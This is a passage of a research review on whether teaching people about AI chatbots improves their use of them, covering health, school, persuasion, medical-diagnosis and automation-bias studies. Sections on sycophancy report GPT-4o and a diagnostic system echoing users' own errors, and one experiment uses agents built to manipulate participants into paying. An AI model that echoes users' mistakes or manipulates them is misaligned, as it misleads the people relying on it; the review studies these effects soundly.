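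The median message from people who read no such advice had seven words, and the rule raised the average length only from 7.3 words to 8.2. Raters who did not know which group an answer came from scored it against two checklists for sound health information, which cover, for example, whether the answer gives numbers for benefits and harms. Without the rule, answers earned about 17% of the possible points on one checklist and 13% on the other. The rule improved scores on both checklists with all three chatbots, but it explained only about 4% to 5% of the variation that remained after accounting for which chatbot people used.

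Rebitschek and colleagues had also written their own prompts for the same three models. More informed prompts got better answers, but even the most informed ones did not bring ChatGPT or Gemini to half the possible score. Some of the shortfall therefore came from the models, so teaching users to write better prompts would not have removed all of it.

The rule closely matched the checklists, since following it meant asking for the things that raters counted. This is not necessarily a fault, because people deciding about screening need to know the benefits, harms and probabilities. But the trial measured only what appeared on the screen and, as in the Oxford trial, a better answer may not lead to a better decision. The low scores are also partly due to the task, because one checklist focused on particular tests such as mammography, while participants were looking for information about screening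 in general.

It may not matter much which prompting advice people get. *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines* (2025) compared three sets of guidelines over three sessions before training and three after. Participants wrote better prompts and had better conversations after training, whichever guidelines they had read. However, practice alone could have produced the improvement, so testing whether the teaching helped would require a group that practised without any guidelines.

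### Teaching doubt in general

In the Estonian school experiment by Puppart and Aru, 36 pupils saw eight mathematics puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer, and decided whether to accept the answer. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Part of the text for the taught group was about writing prompts, but the pupils could not prompt ChatGPT, so only the parts relevant to judging an answer could affect their results.

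Taught pupils accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% for untaught pupils. Taught pupils also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1% for untaught pupils. Only the second difference was statistically significant. But the experiment had too few pupils to exclude a useful reduction in overreliance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in wrong answers accepted runs from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. The paper's title states that the lesson does not reduce overreliance, which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

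Even justified doubt may not help much, because rejecting bad advice improves a person's work only if they can find something better. Across both groups, pupils rejected a wrong answer 69 times and then chose among the four remaining options. They chose correctly 22 times, or 32%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. If that success rate was the same in both groups, the text reduced each pupil's correct answers by about 0.6 out of eight.

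The experiment's design exaggerates the downside, however. When pupils rejected ChatGPT's answer, the researchers removed it from the options, so anyone who rejected a correct answer could no longer choose it. A careful pupil who rejected a correct answer to work out the puzzle alone first would count as underreliant and get the puzzle wrong. In ordinary use, the same pupil might check the answer and then accept it.

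A study that did not involve a language model had a similar result. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, an announcement from the German research centre TRR 318, describes an experiment by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which an AI gave people advice on classifying images and became less reliable over time. Urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

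### Resisting persuasion

General suspicion may be more useful when the danger is persuasion, because people can protect themselves by refusing. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a tutorial called LLMimic, in which people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word in a text, imitate model answers, and pick which of two replies would earn a higher reward. They also see examples of stereotypes and manipulation, and learn how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade. A control group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

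Each of the 274 participants then interacted with one of three AI agents, again assigned at random. One asked for donations to Save the Children. Another tried to get money from them by any means, for no particular cause. The third helped them book a hotel and marked certain hotels as "Featured". The researchers counted participants as persuaded if they paid or chose the hotel the agent was promoting.

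The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the tutorial. If half of the control group had been persuaded, about 37% of the taught group would have been. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 4% to a 65% reduction in the odds (p = 0.045), so the true effect could be negligible. The share of people persuaded fell in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal. Fan and colleagues designed the charity and hotel agents as examples of ethical persuasion, and making people less likely to give to a children's charity is a drawback of the lesson if they would have been glad to give.

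Fan and colleagues see signs that taught participants could still tell honest requests from malicious ones. Among those who paid, the taught group gave more to the charity than the control group did (an average of $71.81 compared with $62.54) and less to the malicious agent ($43.18 compared with $60.82). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and the tutorial may have changed who paid as well as how much, so the comparison is no longer between randomly assigned groups. The hotel scenario offers somewhat better evidence that the tutorial did not make people suspicious of everything. Taught participants were less likely to choose a promoted hotel, but they spent longer with the agent and rated it as more ethical.

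Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups. The tutorial therefore seems to have changed behaviour without changing stated trust any more than the video did, so a questionnaire about trust would not have shown the effect on behaviour.

### Teaching people what to look for

In their health lesson, Ayre and colleagues taught people which questions were risky to ask ChatGPT, which is more specific than warning them about AI errors. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant they would definitely ask ChatGPT, the untaught group averaged 3.12 for the riskier questions. People who had watched the animation averaged 2.42, and those who had seen the images averaged 2.69. For the safer questions, all three groups averaged about 3.9, so the taught groups were more wary only of the riskier questions, at least in what they said they would do.

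Trust in ChatGPT was also lower among those who watched the animation, at 2.58 compared with 3.17 in the control group. If viewers had acted on trust alone, they should have become less willing to ask the safer questions too. But the researchers did not check whether ChatGPT was any worse at the questions they classed as risky. If a newer version answers those questions well, the lesson would discourage a use that could have helped.

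The French school workshop run by Clerc and colleagues also produced fairly selective doubt, but the evidence is weaker. The researchers assigned whole classes to the workshop or the control group by timetable rather than at random, so the classes may have differed from the start. In addition, 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test and 19 others did not finish it, which left 76 taught pupils and 40 untaught. The pupils who stayed may have been keener than those who dropped out.

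Two days after the workshop, each pupil worked through six science problems with a chatbot. Every problem came with a suggested prompt, which the pupil could use or replace. Three of the prompts left out important information and so tended to produce vague or incomplete answers. The problems were on paper so that pupils could not paste them into the chatbot.

| | Untaught | Taught |
|---|---|---|
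| Accepted a complete prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |

Taught pupils were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final scores were modestly higher. They rejected more of the incomplete prompts and only slightly more of the complete ones, but the difference between those two effects was not statistically significant, so some of the change may be a general reluctance to accept suggestions. It is more impressive that more than half of the taught pupils asked follow-up questions to try to improve a poor answer, rather than simply accepting or rejecting it.

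The pupils had practised on problems from other subjects, which makes it less likely that they had just learnt the answers to the test. But the control classes had no workshop of any kind, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra attention.

### When the AI repeats the user's mistakes

In the examples so far, the AI was right or wrong regardless of who was using it. In a conversation, its accuracy can depend on the user, because language models tend to agree with users even when they are wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene tested whether training could teach people to prevent it. Their 60 participants, who had little experience of chatbots, did two tasks before the training and two after it. In each task, they ranked items for an imaginary survival situation alone, discussed their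 ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final one.

Participants who began with a poorer ranking received poorer advice. The more items they had wrongly placed among the most important, the more such items the chatbot recommended. A bad idea that a person typed in could thus be repeated in what looked like a second opinion. People whose advice repeated more of their own errors tended to end with worse rankings.

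Everyone watched a short video on AI that mentioned sycophancy. The control group then learnt five general rules for clearer prompts, while the other group learnt five ways to get independent advice, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt, asking for criticism and requesting evidence. Because both groups were taught, the experiment compares two lessons and cannot show whether either is better than no lesson.

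The special lesson had no detectable effect on the accuracy of final rankings, and it did not reduce the overall share of users' errors that the chatbot repeated. The one improvement was that GPT-4o became less likely to put a wrong item in exactly the same position as the user had. The odds of this fell by 74% relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 27% to 91%). A related measure was how closely the chatbot's order for shared wrong items followed the user's. The specially taught group started higher on this measure, and unusually high starting figures tend to fall by themselves, so the lesson may explain only part of the drop.

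With 60 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. But the result also fits what happened to the Estonian pupils. Removing a wrong suggestion helps little if nothing better replaces it, and a chatbot that stops copying the user's ranking does not necessarily give the right one.

### Does the pattern hold?

The table sorts the experiments by what people learnt and by whether they were right to follow the AI. It leaves out comparisons between two lessons because they have no untaught group.

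| Study | What people learnt | Where the AI was helpful or its request harmless | Where the AI was wrong or its request harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Effective ways to use it | Slightly better work | Fewer correct answers, but uncertain |
| Chen and Bao | How to use it in an examination | Better grades | Not tested separately |
| Rebitschek and colleagues | What to ask about | Moderately better answers from the AI | Not tested separately |
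| Puppart and Aru | How it works and fails | More good advice rejected | No clear change |
| Fan and colleagues | How models learn and persuade | Fewer people persuaded | Fewer people persuaded |
| Ayre and colleagues | Which questions are risky | No change in plans to ask safer questions | Less willing to ask riskier ones |
| Clerc and colleagues (not randomised) | Prompting and judging answers | Little change | Fewer poor prompts accepted, more follow-up questions |

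The expected pattern holds only in part. Teaching people to get more from the AI helped where the AI was useful, though the three experiments measured quite different things, and in one of them only the chatbot's replies improved. The evidence that such teaching does harm where the AI is wrong consists of a single business case and a difference that could be due to chance, so it is a serious warning but doesn't establish a general rule.

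Lessons that taught people to doubt AI had less consistent effects. The Estonian text had the expected drawback without a clear benefit. LLMimic made people harder to persuade, apparently for good purposes as well as bad. The health lesson and the French workshop were better at discouraging particular uses while leaving others almost unchanged.

The more selective lessons all gave people something they could recognize without knowing the right answer. Before the AI replies, a person can see that a question asks for a personal diagnosis or that a prompt leaves out half the problem. The Estonian pupils, by contrast, had to find an error in a plausible piece of mathematics, and the consultants had to notice that a remark in an interview undermined a spreadsheet. General knowledge about language models helps little with either task. This difference would also explain the follow-up questions in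 the French workshop, but no experiment has yet tested it against the simpler explanation that longer or better-made lessons work better.

A direct test would randomly assign people to get no lesson, a lesson in prompting or a lesson in spotting a particular kind of error, and then give them several tasks that the AI does well and several that it gets wrong. It would need more people than most of these experiments had. If the overview lowers accuracy on the brand case by as much as it seemed to, researchers would need a little over 300 people in each of the two AI groups, compared with about 120 in the BCG study, to have an 80% chance of detecting the harm.

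## Why did one trial of physicians find no benefit from AI and another a large one?

Practising doctors know far more medicine than the people in the Oxford trial, so they should be better at recognizing a right answer and rejecting a wrong one. Yet two trials in which doctors diagnosed written cases with a language model got very different results. American physicians without AI training gained about two percentage points from GPT-4, which could easily be chance. Pakistani physicians who had taken a course on language models gained 27.5 points from GPT-4o. We can't tell whether the course caused the difference, because neither trial randomly assigned who took one and the trials differed in many other ways.

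### Two trials with almost the same test

For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 physicians through three American academic medical centres in late 2023. About half were residents, who are still training in a specialty. Everyone could use their normal resources, such as Google or the medical reference site UpToDate, and a randomly chosen half also had GPT-4. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which physicians had GPT-4 scored each part.

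Neither group received training in prompting. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that training could have improved the results, but they wanted to test chatbots as hospitals were then giving them to staff, with little or no instruction. The trial was therefore a fair test of those conditions.

The confidence interval for the effect of GPT-4 on the physicians' scores ran from a loss of four points to a gain of eight. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that this excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. With a prompt the researchers had refined over several rounds, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher on the cases than the control group (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

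The doctors with access therefore made little use of the information the model could provide, although all 22 whose transcripts survived had consulted it. They may have prompted it badly, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The trial did not test either explanation.

The Pakistani trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, ran from December 2024 to May 2025. All participants completed training before the researchers randomly gave half of them GPT-4o. The trial's registration, *The Impact of Large Language Models on Diagnostic Reasoning* (ClinicalTrials.Veeva), required at least ten hours of instruction, with hands-on practice in prompting and evaluating answers. LUMS, the Lahore university that led the trial, reports that everyone had 20 hours, which included learning to recognize when the AI is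 wrong.

| | United States | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 50, with a median of three years in practice | 58 who finished, with full or provisional registration |
| AI training | None in prompting, for either group | 20 hours, for both groups |
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Time | 60 minutes for up to six cases | 75 minutes for up to six cases |
| Cases | Real patients, adapted from a 1994 study | Source not given in the registration |
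| Resources without AI | Anything except language models, such as UpToDate and Google | Anything except language models, such as PubMed and Google without AI Overviews |
| Score with AI | 76% (median) | 71.4% (mean) |
| Score without AI | 74% (median) | 42.6% (mean) |
| Adjusted effect of AI | +2 points (−4 to +8) | +27.5 points (+22.8 to +32.2) |
| Model alone | 16 points above physicians without AI | 11.5 points above physicians with AI |

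The scoring was one of the few things the trials had in common. *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), a second registration of the Pakistani trial, sets out a points scheme almost identical to the American one. But one trial's graders may still have been stricter than the other's, so the same answer might have earned different scores.

Both groups had taken the course, so the 27.5-point difference estimates GPT-4o's effect on doctors who have completed such training. Nobody in the trial used GPT-4o without the course, so the results can't show what the course added. The trial's abstract nevertheless concludes that the result underscores a "critical need for AI education".

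### What else could explain the gap?

The two effects differ by 25.5 points, and the trials' confidence intervals imply a rough 95% interval of 18 to 33 points for that difference. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, so some real difference between the trials almost certainly caused it.

The most obvious difference is between the control groups. Doctors without AI scored 74% in the American trial and 43% in the Pakistani one. The Pakistani doctors who had both the course and GPT-4o scored slightly lower than the American doctors who had neither. The Pakistani cases may have been harder or the graders stricter. The doctors may also have been less experienced, since new graduates with provisional registration could take part. Access to paid reference works could also explain some of the gap.

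The course could conceivably have lowered the control group's scores, because someone who has just spent 20 hours learning to use ChatGPT might make less effort when told to work without it. But the control group spent slightly longer on each case than the AI group, which suggests that they had not given up.

Doctors who score low without AI have more room to improve with it. In the American trial, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than unaided doctors. In the Pakistani trial, GPT-4o alone scored about 39 points higher, the sum of the 27.5 points doctors gained by using it and the 11.5 points by which it still outscored them. With AI, the American doctors closed about an eighth of their gap and the Pakistani doctors about 70% of theirs. If the Americans had also closed 70%, they would have gained about 11 points, which is above the top of their confidence interval. The larger gap in the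 Pakistani trial therefore probably explains a good part of the difference between the trials' results but not all of it, although the 16-point figure is very uncertain.

Training might explain the rest, but less experienced doctors may also be more willing to accept suggestions, just as laypeople in the tutoring experiment wrongly overruled the AI less often than tutors did. The doctors in the later trial also had another year to get used to chatbots. A better model is a less likely explanation, because GPT-4o on its own scored only about 83% in Pakistan, compared with 92% for GPT-4 in the United States. But that comparison, too, would be misleading if the Pakistani cases were harder.

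Another trial shows how much the effect can vary between countries. In *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making*, a random half of 249 physicians in Kenya, Indonesia and the Netherlands got access to GPT-4o. Access raised scores by 18 points in Kenya, 10.7 in Indonesia and 7.2 in the Netherlands. It also narrowed the gap in performance between Kenyan and Dutch doctors, as expected if AI helps most where unaided scores are low. If only the Kenyan doctors had taken a course, readers might have wrongly attributed to it the whole difference of almost 11 points between the effects in Kenya and the Netherlands.

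Scores from separate trials are not interchangeable, even when the training and the model match. In a later Pakistani trial, one group of physicians with 20 hours of training and sound advice from GPT-4o scored 84.9%, 13.5 points more than the AI group in the first trial. Both groups had 75 minutes for six cases, but the later group received ready-made recommendations instead of prompting the model, and the cases or the grading may also have changed.

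Pooling many trials would not solve this problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which doctors with language models did better on average than doctors without them on several measures of diagnosis. The benefit varied with the model, the study design and the type of case, and the risks of bias were substantial. One of those risks is that researchers or journals may be less likely to publish trials that find no benefit. A meta-analysis could compare trials that trained doctors to use the AI with trials that didn't, but the trials would probably still differ in their cases and in their doctors' country and experience.

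### Untrained doctors can benefit too

If a lack of training had been the main obstacle in the American trial, untrained doctors should also do badly with GPT-4 on other medical tasks. The same research group tested one such task at almost the same time, in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025), with 92 physicians recruited through the same three medical centres. The physicians had to decide what to do for a patient, such as whether to order a biopsy or wait, rather than name a disease, and they received new information as each of the five cases developed. They learned how to access and use the system and could get technical help, but had no formal training in prompting.

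Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and doctors without it 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). The scoring gave credit for a very wide range of sensible actions, so a low percentage does not necessarily mean that a doctor managed the patients badly. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, so the doctors who used it, with hardly any instruction, gained nearly all the benefit the model could provide on this measure.

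Part of the gain may come from longer answers. The graders gave points for correct statements and took none away for wrong ones, so a doctor who wrote more had more chances to score. When the researchers adjusted for length, the advantage fell to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7). That adjustment may understate the benefit, since an AI that reminds a doctor to arrange a follow-up visit makes the answer both longer and better. Separate ratings of possible harm differed little between the groups. Doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes more on each case, which could matter in a busy clinic.

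The management trial counts against the idea that doctors need a long course before a language model can help them at all. Trained doctors might have gained even more, so the trial doesn't show that training is useless. The same kind of doctor, with the same model and almost no instruction, gained clearly on one task and perhaps not at all on another.

Changing the product can also help. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested 70 other physicians using the cases and scoring from the first American trial. They wrote GPT-4's detailed instructions in advance, so the doctors did not have to work out how to prompt it. The system analysed each case, listed where its conclusions agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, and criticized each diagnosis. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards.

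Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources. GPT-4 alone did about as well as in the earlier trial, so Everett and colleagues attribute the gains to the redesigned system rather than a better model. This comparison across trials is much safer than the one between Pakistan and the United States, because the cases and scoring were identical and unaided doctors scored almost the same in both trials. However, about 39% of the doctors in this trial used generative AI every week, compared with 16% who used ChatGPT that often in the first trial, and this extra experience may have helped them.

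In the new trial, the 75% came from the answers that the second group gave before seeing the AI's analysis, so some of that group's seven-point gain may come from looking at each case twice. The ten-point gain when the AI went first does not have this problem, because those doctors answered only once.

The redesigned system did not always provide an independent opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, but only 3% of the time when the AI went first. The AI seems to have copied the doctor's ideas, as GPT-4o did in the survival exercise. Letting the AI go first avoids this but may lead the doctor to copy the AI.

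The way the AI presents its advice can matter even without a redesign of the whole system. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several formats on radiology cases and found a large effect. Physicians who saw the model's standard output were five points more accurate than those without advice, and physicians who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate, though neither gain was statistically significant. Two trials of the same model can therefore test quite different kinds of help.

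### When trained doctors get wrong advice

A course that covers AI errors should be most useful when the AI is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 Pakistani physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. All of them could consult GPT-4o's recommendations on six cases, along with their usual resources. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

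Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given partly wrong ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% with partly wrong ones, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. All the doctors were free to ignore the recommendations.

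These averages understate the harm done by each error, because only three of the six recommendations were wrong. If the errors affected only those three cases, reasoning scores on them would have fallen by about 28 points, and correct first-choice diagnoses by about 37 points. The doctors would still have named the right disease in more than half of those cases, so many of them evidently noticed the error or trusted their own judgement.

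A product that was wrong half the time would be unusually bad. A model that made such errors in one case out of ten would, on the same assumption, lower average reasoning scores by only about three points. Those errors would still matter to the patients affected, and they would be easy to miss in a trial that reported only an average.

The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have prevented a larger drop or made no difference. It also had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether partly wrong advice is better than none. The doctors who got partly wrong advice scored far higher than the unaided doctors in the earlier Pakistani trial, but scores differed greatly between the two trials even among doctors who got sound advice.

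### Citations as a guide to accuracy

Doctors would find it easier to use an AI well if they could see how likely each answer was to be right, which is some of the information that Hullman and colleagues want experiments to provide. Citations can serve as an imperfect cue to accuracy, and Chanda and colleagues measured how doctors responded to them.

The 46 physicians, who worked in dermatology in 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw an AI's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, though some of the rise could have come from thinking about each question a second time.

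When doctors started out wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. When they started out right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. These two reliance rates suggest that the doctors were neither ignoring the AI nor following it blindly. But both rates varied greatly depending on how the doctors judged the citations.

| | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to support it |
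|---|---|---|
| Adopted the AI's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted the AI's wrong answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

It was reasonable to pay attention to citations. When most of the doctors who rated a question thought that at least one citation supported the AI's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. Apparent support was a fairly valid cue, in Brunswik's terms, but it misled doctors in the minority of cases where a passage was about the right disease or drug but did not establish the answer. Teaching doctors to ignore citations would therefore probably do more harm than good. It would be more useful to teach them to check whether a passage proves the answer or only concerns the same subject.

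The figures for wrong advice are imprecise because they come from only 48 decisions. The researchers also did not randomly vary the quality of the citations. A doctor who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it in the passage, in which case the citation did not cause the change of mind. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle the question by pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, contradict it or merely concern the same topic. Giving a random half of the doctors a lesson would also show whether training helps them tell these passages apart.

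### Better records, but not clearly healthier patients

All these trials used written cases or exam questions. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested a language model in 16 Kenyan clinics with 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The clinicians were 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that physicians do in richer countries. For a random half of them, the model was built into the electronic records system, where it checked their notes and alerted them if something seemed wrong.

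Officers with the model had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis compared with officers without it, and their recorded treatment plans improved by a similar amount. But the model had no clear effect on how often treatment failed within 14 days, which happened to 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the model and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Treatment rarely failed in either group, so even a very good system could not have prevented many failures.

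The officers often disregarded good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts and rated the advice safe and appropriate in about 92%. The officers followed it fully in only about a fifth of cases and partly in another 57%. The experts thought 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. Relying too little on the AI was probably a larger problem in these clinics than relying too much, and a course that mainly warned clinicians about AI errors could have made it worse.

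### How to find out what training adds

The first Pakistani trial shows that trained doctors can gain a great deal from a language model on written cases. The model can still mislead them, even after 20 hours of teaching that covered its errors. None of these trials randomly assigned the teaching, so they can't show how much it contributed to the gain or reduced the harm.

Testing the same doctors before and after a course is not enough to show that the course helped. In *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence*, general practitioners and internists scored higher on clinical scenarios with AI after a tailored course than before it. But they had volunteered for the course, and the analysis included only those who finished both tests, so they were probably keener on AI than most doctors. They may also have improved because the first test gave them practice.

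A trial that isolates the effect of training would use the two-by-two design with doctors who have not yet taken any such course. Half would take a 20-hour course on language models, and the other half an equally long course on diagnosis with the same practice cases but no AI. Without the second course, the researchers could not tell whether doctors had learnt to use the AI or had improved at diagnosis, as the novices in the lung cancer experiment did. Half the doctors from each course would get the AI for the test. All the doctors would face the same cases, and the same graders would mark all the answers without knowing who had written them.

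The analysis should include people who drop out of the course. If the researchers recruited doctors in several countries and randomly assigned the courses separately within each, they would not mistake differences between countries for an effect of training.

Some of the AI's recommendations should be wrong. At a realistic error rate, a doctor who works through six cases might never see a mistake, so the researchers could include more errors and report results separately for right and wrong advice. A hospital could then weight the two results by how often its own product is wrong. The estimate would be approximate, because doctors who see many errors in an hour may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

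The trial would have to be much larger than those in the United States and Pakistan. If scores vary as much as they did in the first American trial, about 150 physicians would give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between AI's effects on trained and untrained physicians. Detecting a five-point difference would require almost 600. If a hospital had already decided to buy the AI and only wanted to know whether to pay for the course, it could give everyone the AI and randomly assign the course. About 150 physicians would then be enough to detect a five-point benefit from training. A third group could skip the course and use a redesigned system like the one by Everett and colleagues.

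## Why does training sometimes fail to prevent overreliance?

The Pakistani physicians had spent 20 hours learning about language models, including how they go wrong, but partly wrong advice still lowered their scores. The consultants who took an overview of prompting seemed to make more mistakes on the brand case. Long before chatbots existed, researchers studying cockpits and control rooms had similarly found that training helped operators with only some kinds of error.

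### Lessons from cockpits and control rooms

**Automation bias** is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from the system, and an omission error when they overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, a tenant who asks a chatbot to find unfair terms in a lease might dispute a normal term, or sign a lease with an unfair term that the chatbot didn't mention.

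The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues measured both errors for NASA in the 1990s. In one experiment, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, 80 students flew simulated flights, following a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the gauges or map contradicted every one. Overall, the aid still raised correct responses from about 84 to 89 out of 100.

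These students underestimated the aid's reliability, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. A lesson that only lowered their opinion of its reliability would not have addressed the cause of their overreliance.

A second experiment, with 144 students, compared three kinds of training. The first group learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and the second learned that they must. The third learned about commission and omission errors and how to avoid them. On average, the third group followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for the first group and 3.31 for the second. Omission errors did not differ significantly between the groups. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen had no significant effect on either type of error, and neither did working in pairs.

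Teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors by about a third but did not clearly reduce omission errors. A likely reason is that a wrong instruction gives people an occasion to check, but when an alarm fails to sound, they can catch the problem only by watching the gauges all the time.

Researchers in Berlin tried letting trainees experience an automated aid's failures instead of only hearing about them. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment in which engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that raised alarms, diagnosed faults and suggested repairs. All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter told them afterwards how many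 faults they had caught.

When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 80% of the students who had only heard about failures missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. But when the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of all the students carried out the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues summarize, trainees experienced wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms. They checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system any more closely when the aid reported no fault.

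With only 23 students in the analysis, the 2008 experiment could not rule out a moderate effect on commission errors. But together, the two Berlin experiments suggest that people learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail. That is sensible if the other functions work well. It also means a lesson about invented citations may do little to make people check a chatbot's arithmetic.

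In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The conclusion about training is true if "prevent" means "eliminate", but the experiments by Skitka and by the Berlin group show that training can reduce particular errors, sometimes by a lot.

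### Checking takes effort

People who have learned that a chatbot makes mistakes still have to find another source, read it and compare the two, which takes as long as it did before training. In its summary of the crew experiment, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) links automation bias to a general human preference for "the road of least cognitive effort". Parasuraman and Manzey found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not fix this.

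In the Berlin simulation, students had to click to see each reading, so the effort they put into checking could be measured. Each reading disappeared after ten seconds, and students had two other tasks to do at the same time. While the aid was reporting no fault, those who had experienced missed alarms called up about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for the others. The training worked by getting people to check more, so its benefit might shrink in a busier job.

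Lack of effort cannot explain every error, however. About a fifth of the students who carried out the wrong repair (only three or four people) had looked at all the readings they needed to see that the diagnosis was false.

The AI's explanations do not necessarily save effort either. In the tutoring experiment in *AI Knows Best?*, people spent about six or seven seconds on each decision when they saw only the AI's verdict, and ten to twelve when it came with written reasoning. The extra reading did not significantly improve their accuracy. The reasoning comes from the same source as the verdict, so reading it is not an independent check.

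### A warning does not point to the wrong answer

People who are told that an AI is wrong one time in five still don't know which of its answers are wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested several warnings in three experiments. Participants diagnosed an imaginary disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and got ten wrong, always those with the same narrow majority of one colour.

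In the first experiment, some participants learned that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others that 80% were correct. The second and third used a general warning that AI can be biased and make errors. The table shows the share of mistakes on the ten samples the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | Warned of errors | Told "80% correct" | No such information | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
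| First (175 people) | 13% | 20% | 29% | Not tested |
| Second (198 people) | About 17% | Not tested | About 30% | Not tested |
| Third (243 people) | 32% | Not tested | 35% | 4% |

The warnings helped in the first two experiments, though in the first the benefit was statistically clear only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. The third experiment used the same warning as the second and almost the same procedure, but the difference between warned and unwarned people could have been due to chance. Both groups did far worse than people who had no AI, so the samples were not too hard for them to judge.

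Participants had noticed that the AI made mistakes. More than 80% of both AI groups in the third experiment reported errors, and on average they estimated the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. In the first experiment, the people who received no information about accuracy estimated the error rate best but made the most mistakes. Evidently, people can have an accurate idea of how often an AI fails and still habitually follow it.

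The AI made errors only on samples in which the two colours were nearly balanced, so a better warning could have told people to look twice at those samples. Vicente and Matute did not test such a warning, which would resemble the more selective lessons in the health and school experiments. Developers could write one only if they knew where their product's errors were concentrated.

The general warnings did have one advantage over the text for Estonian pupils, which made the pupils reject more good advice. In the first experiment, where the warning gave the error rate, people were no less accurate on samples that the AI labelled correctly. This may be because anyone who doubted a label could check it by looking at the cells, while a mathematics puzzle was much harder for the Estonian pupils to check.

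### Familiarity and forgetting

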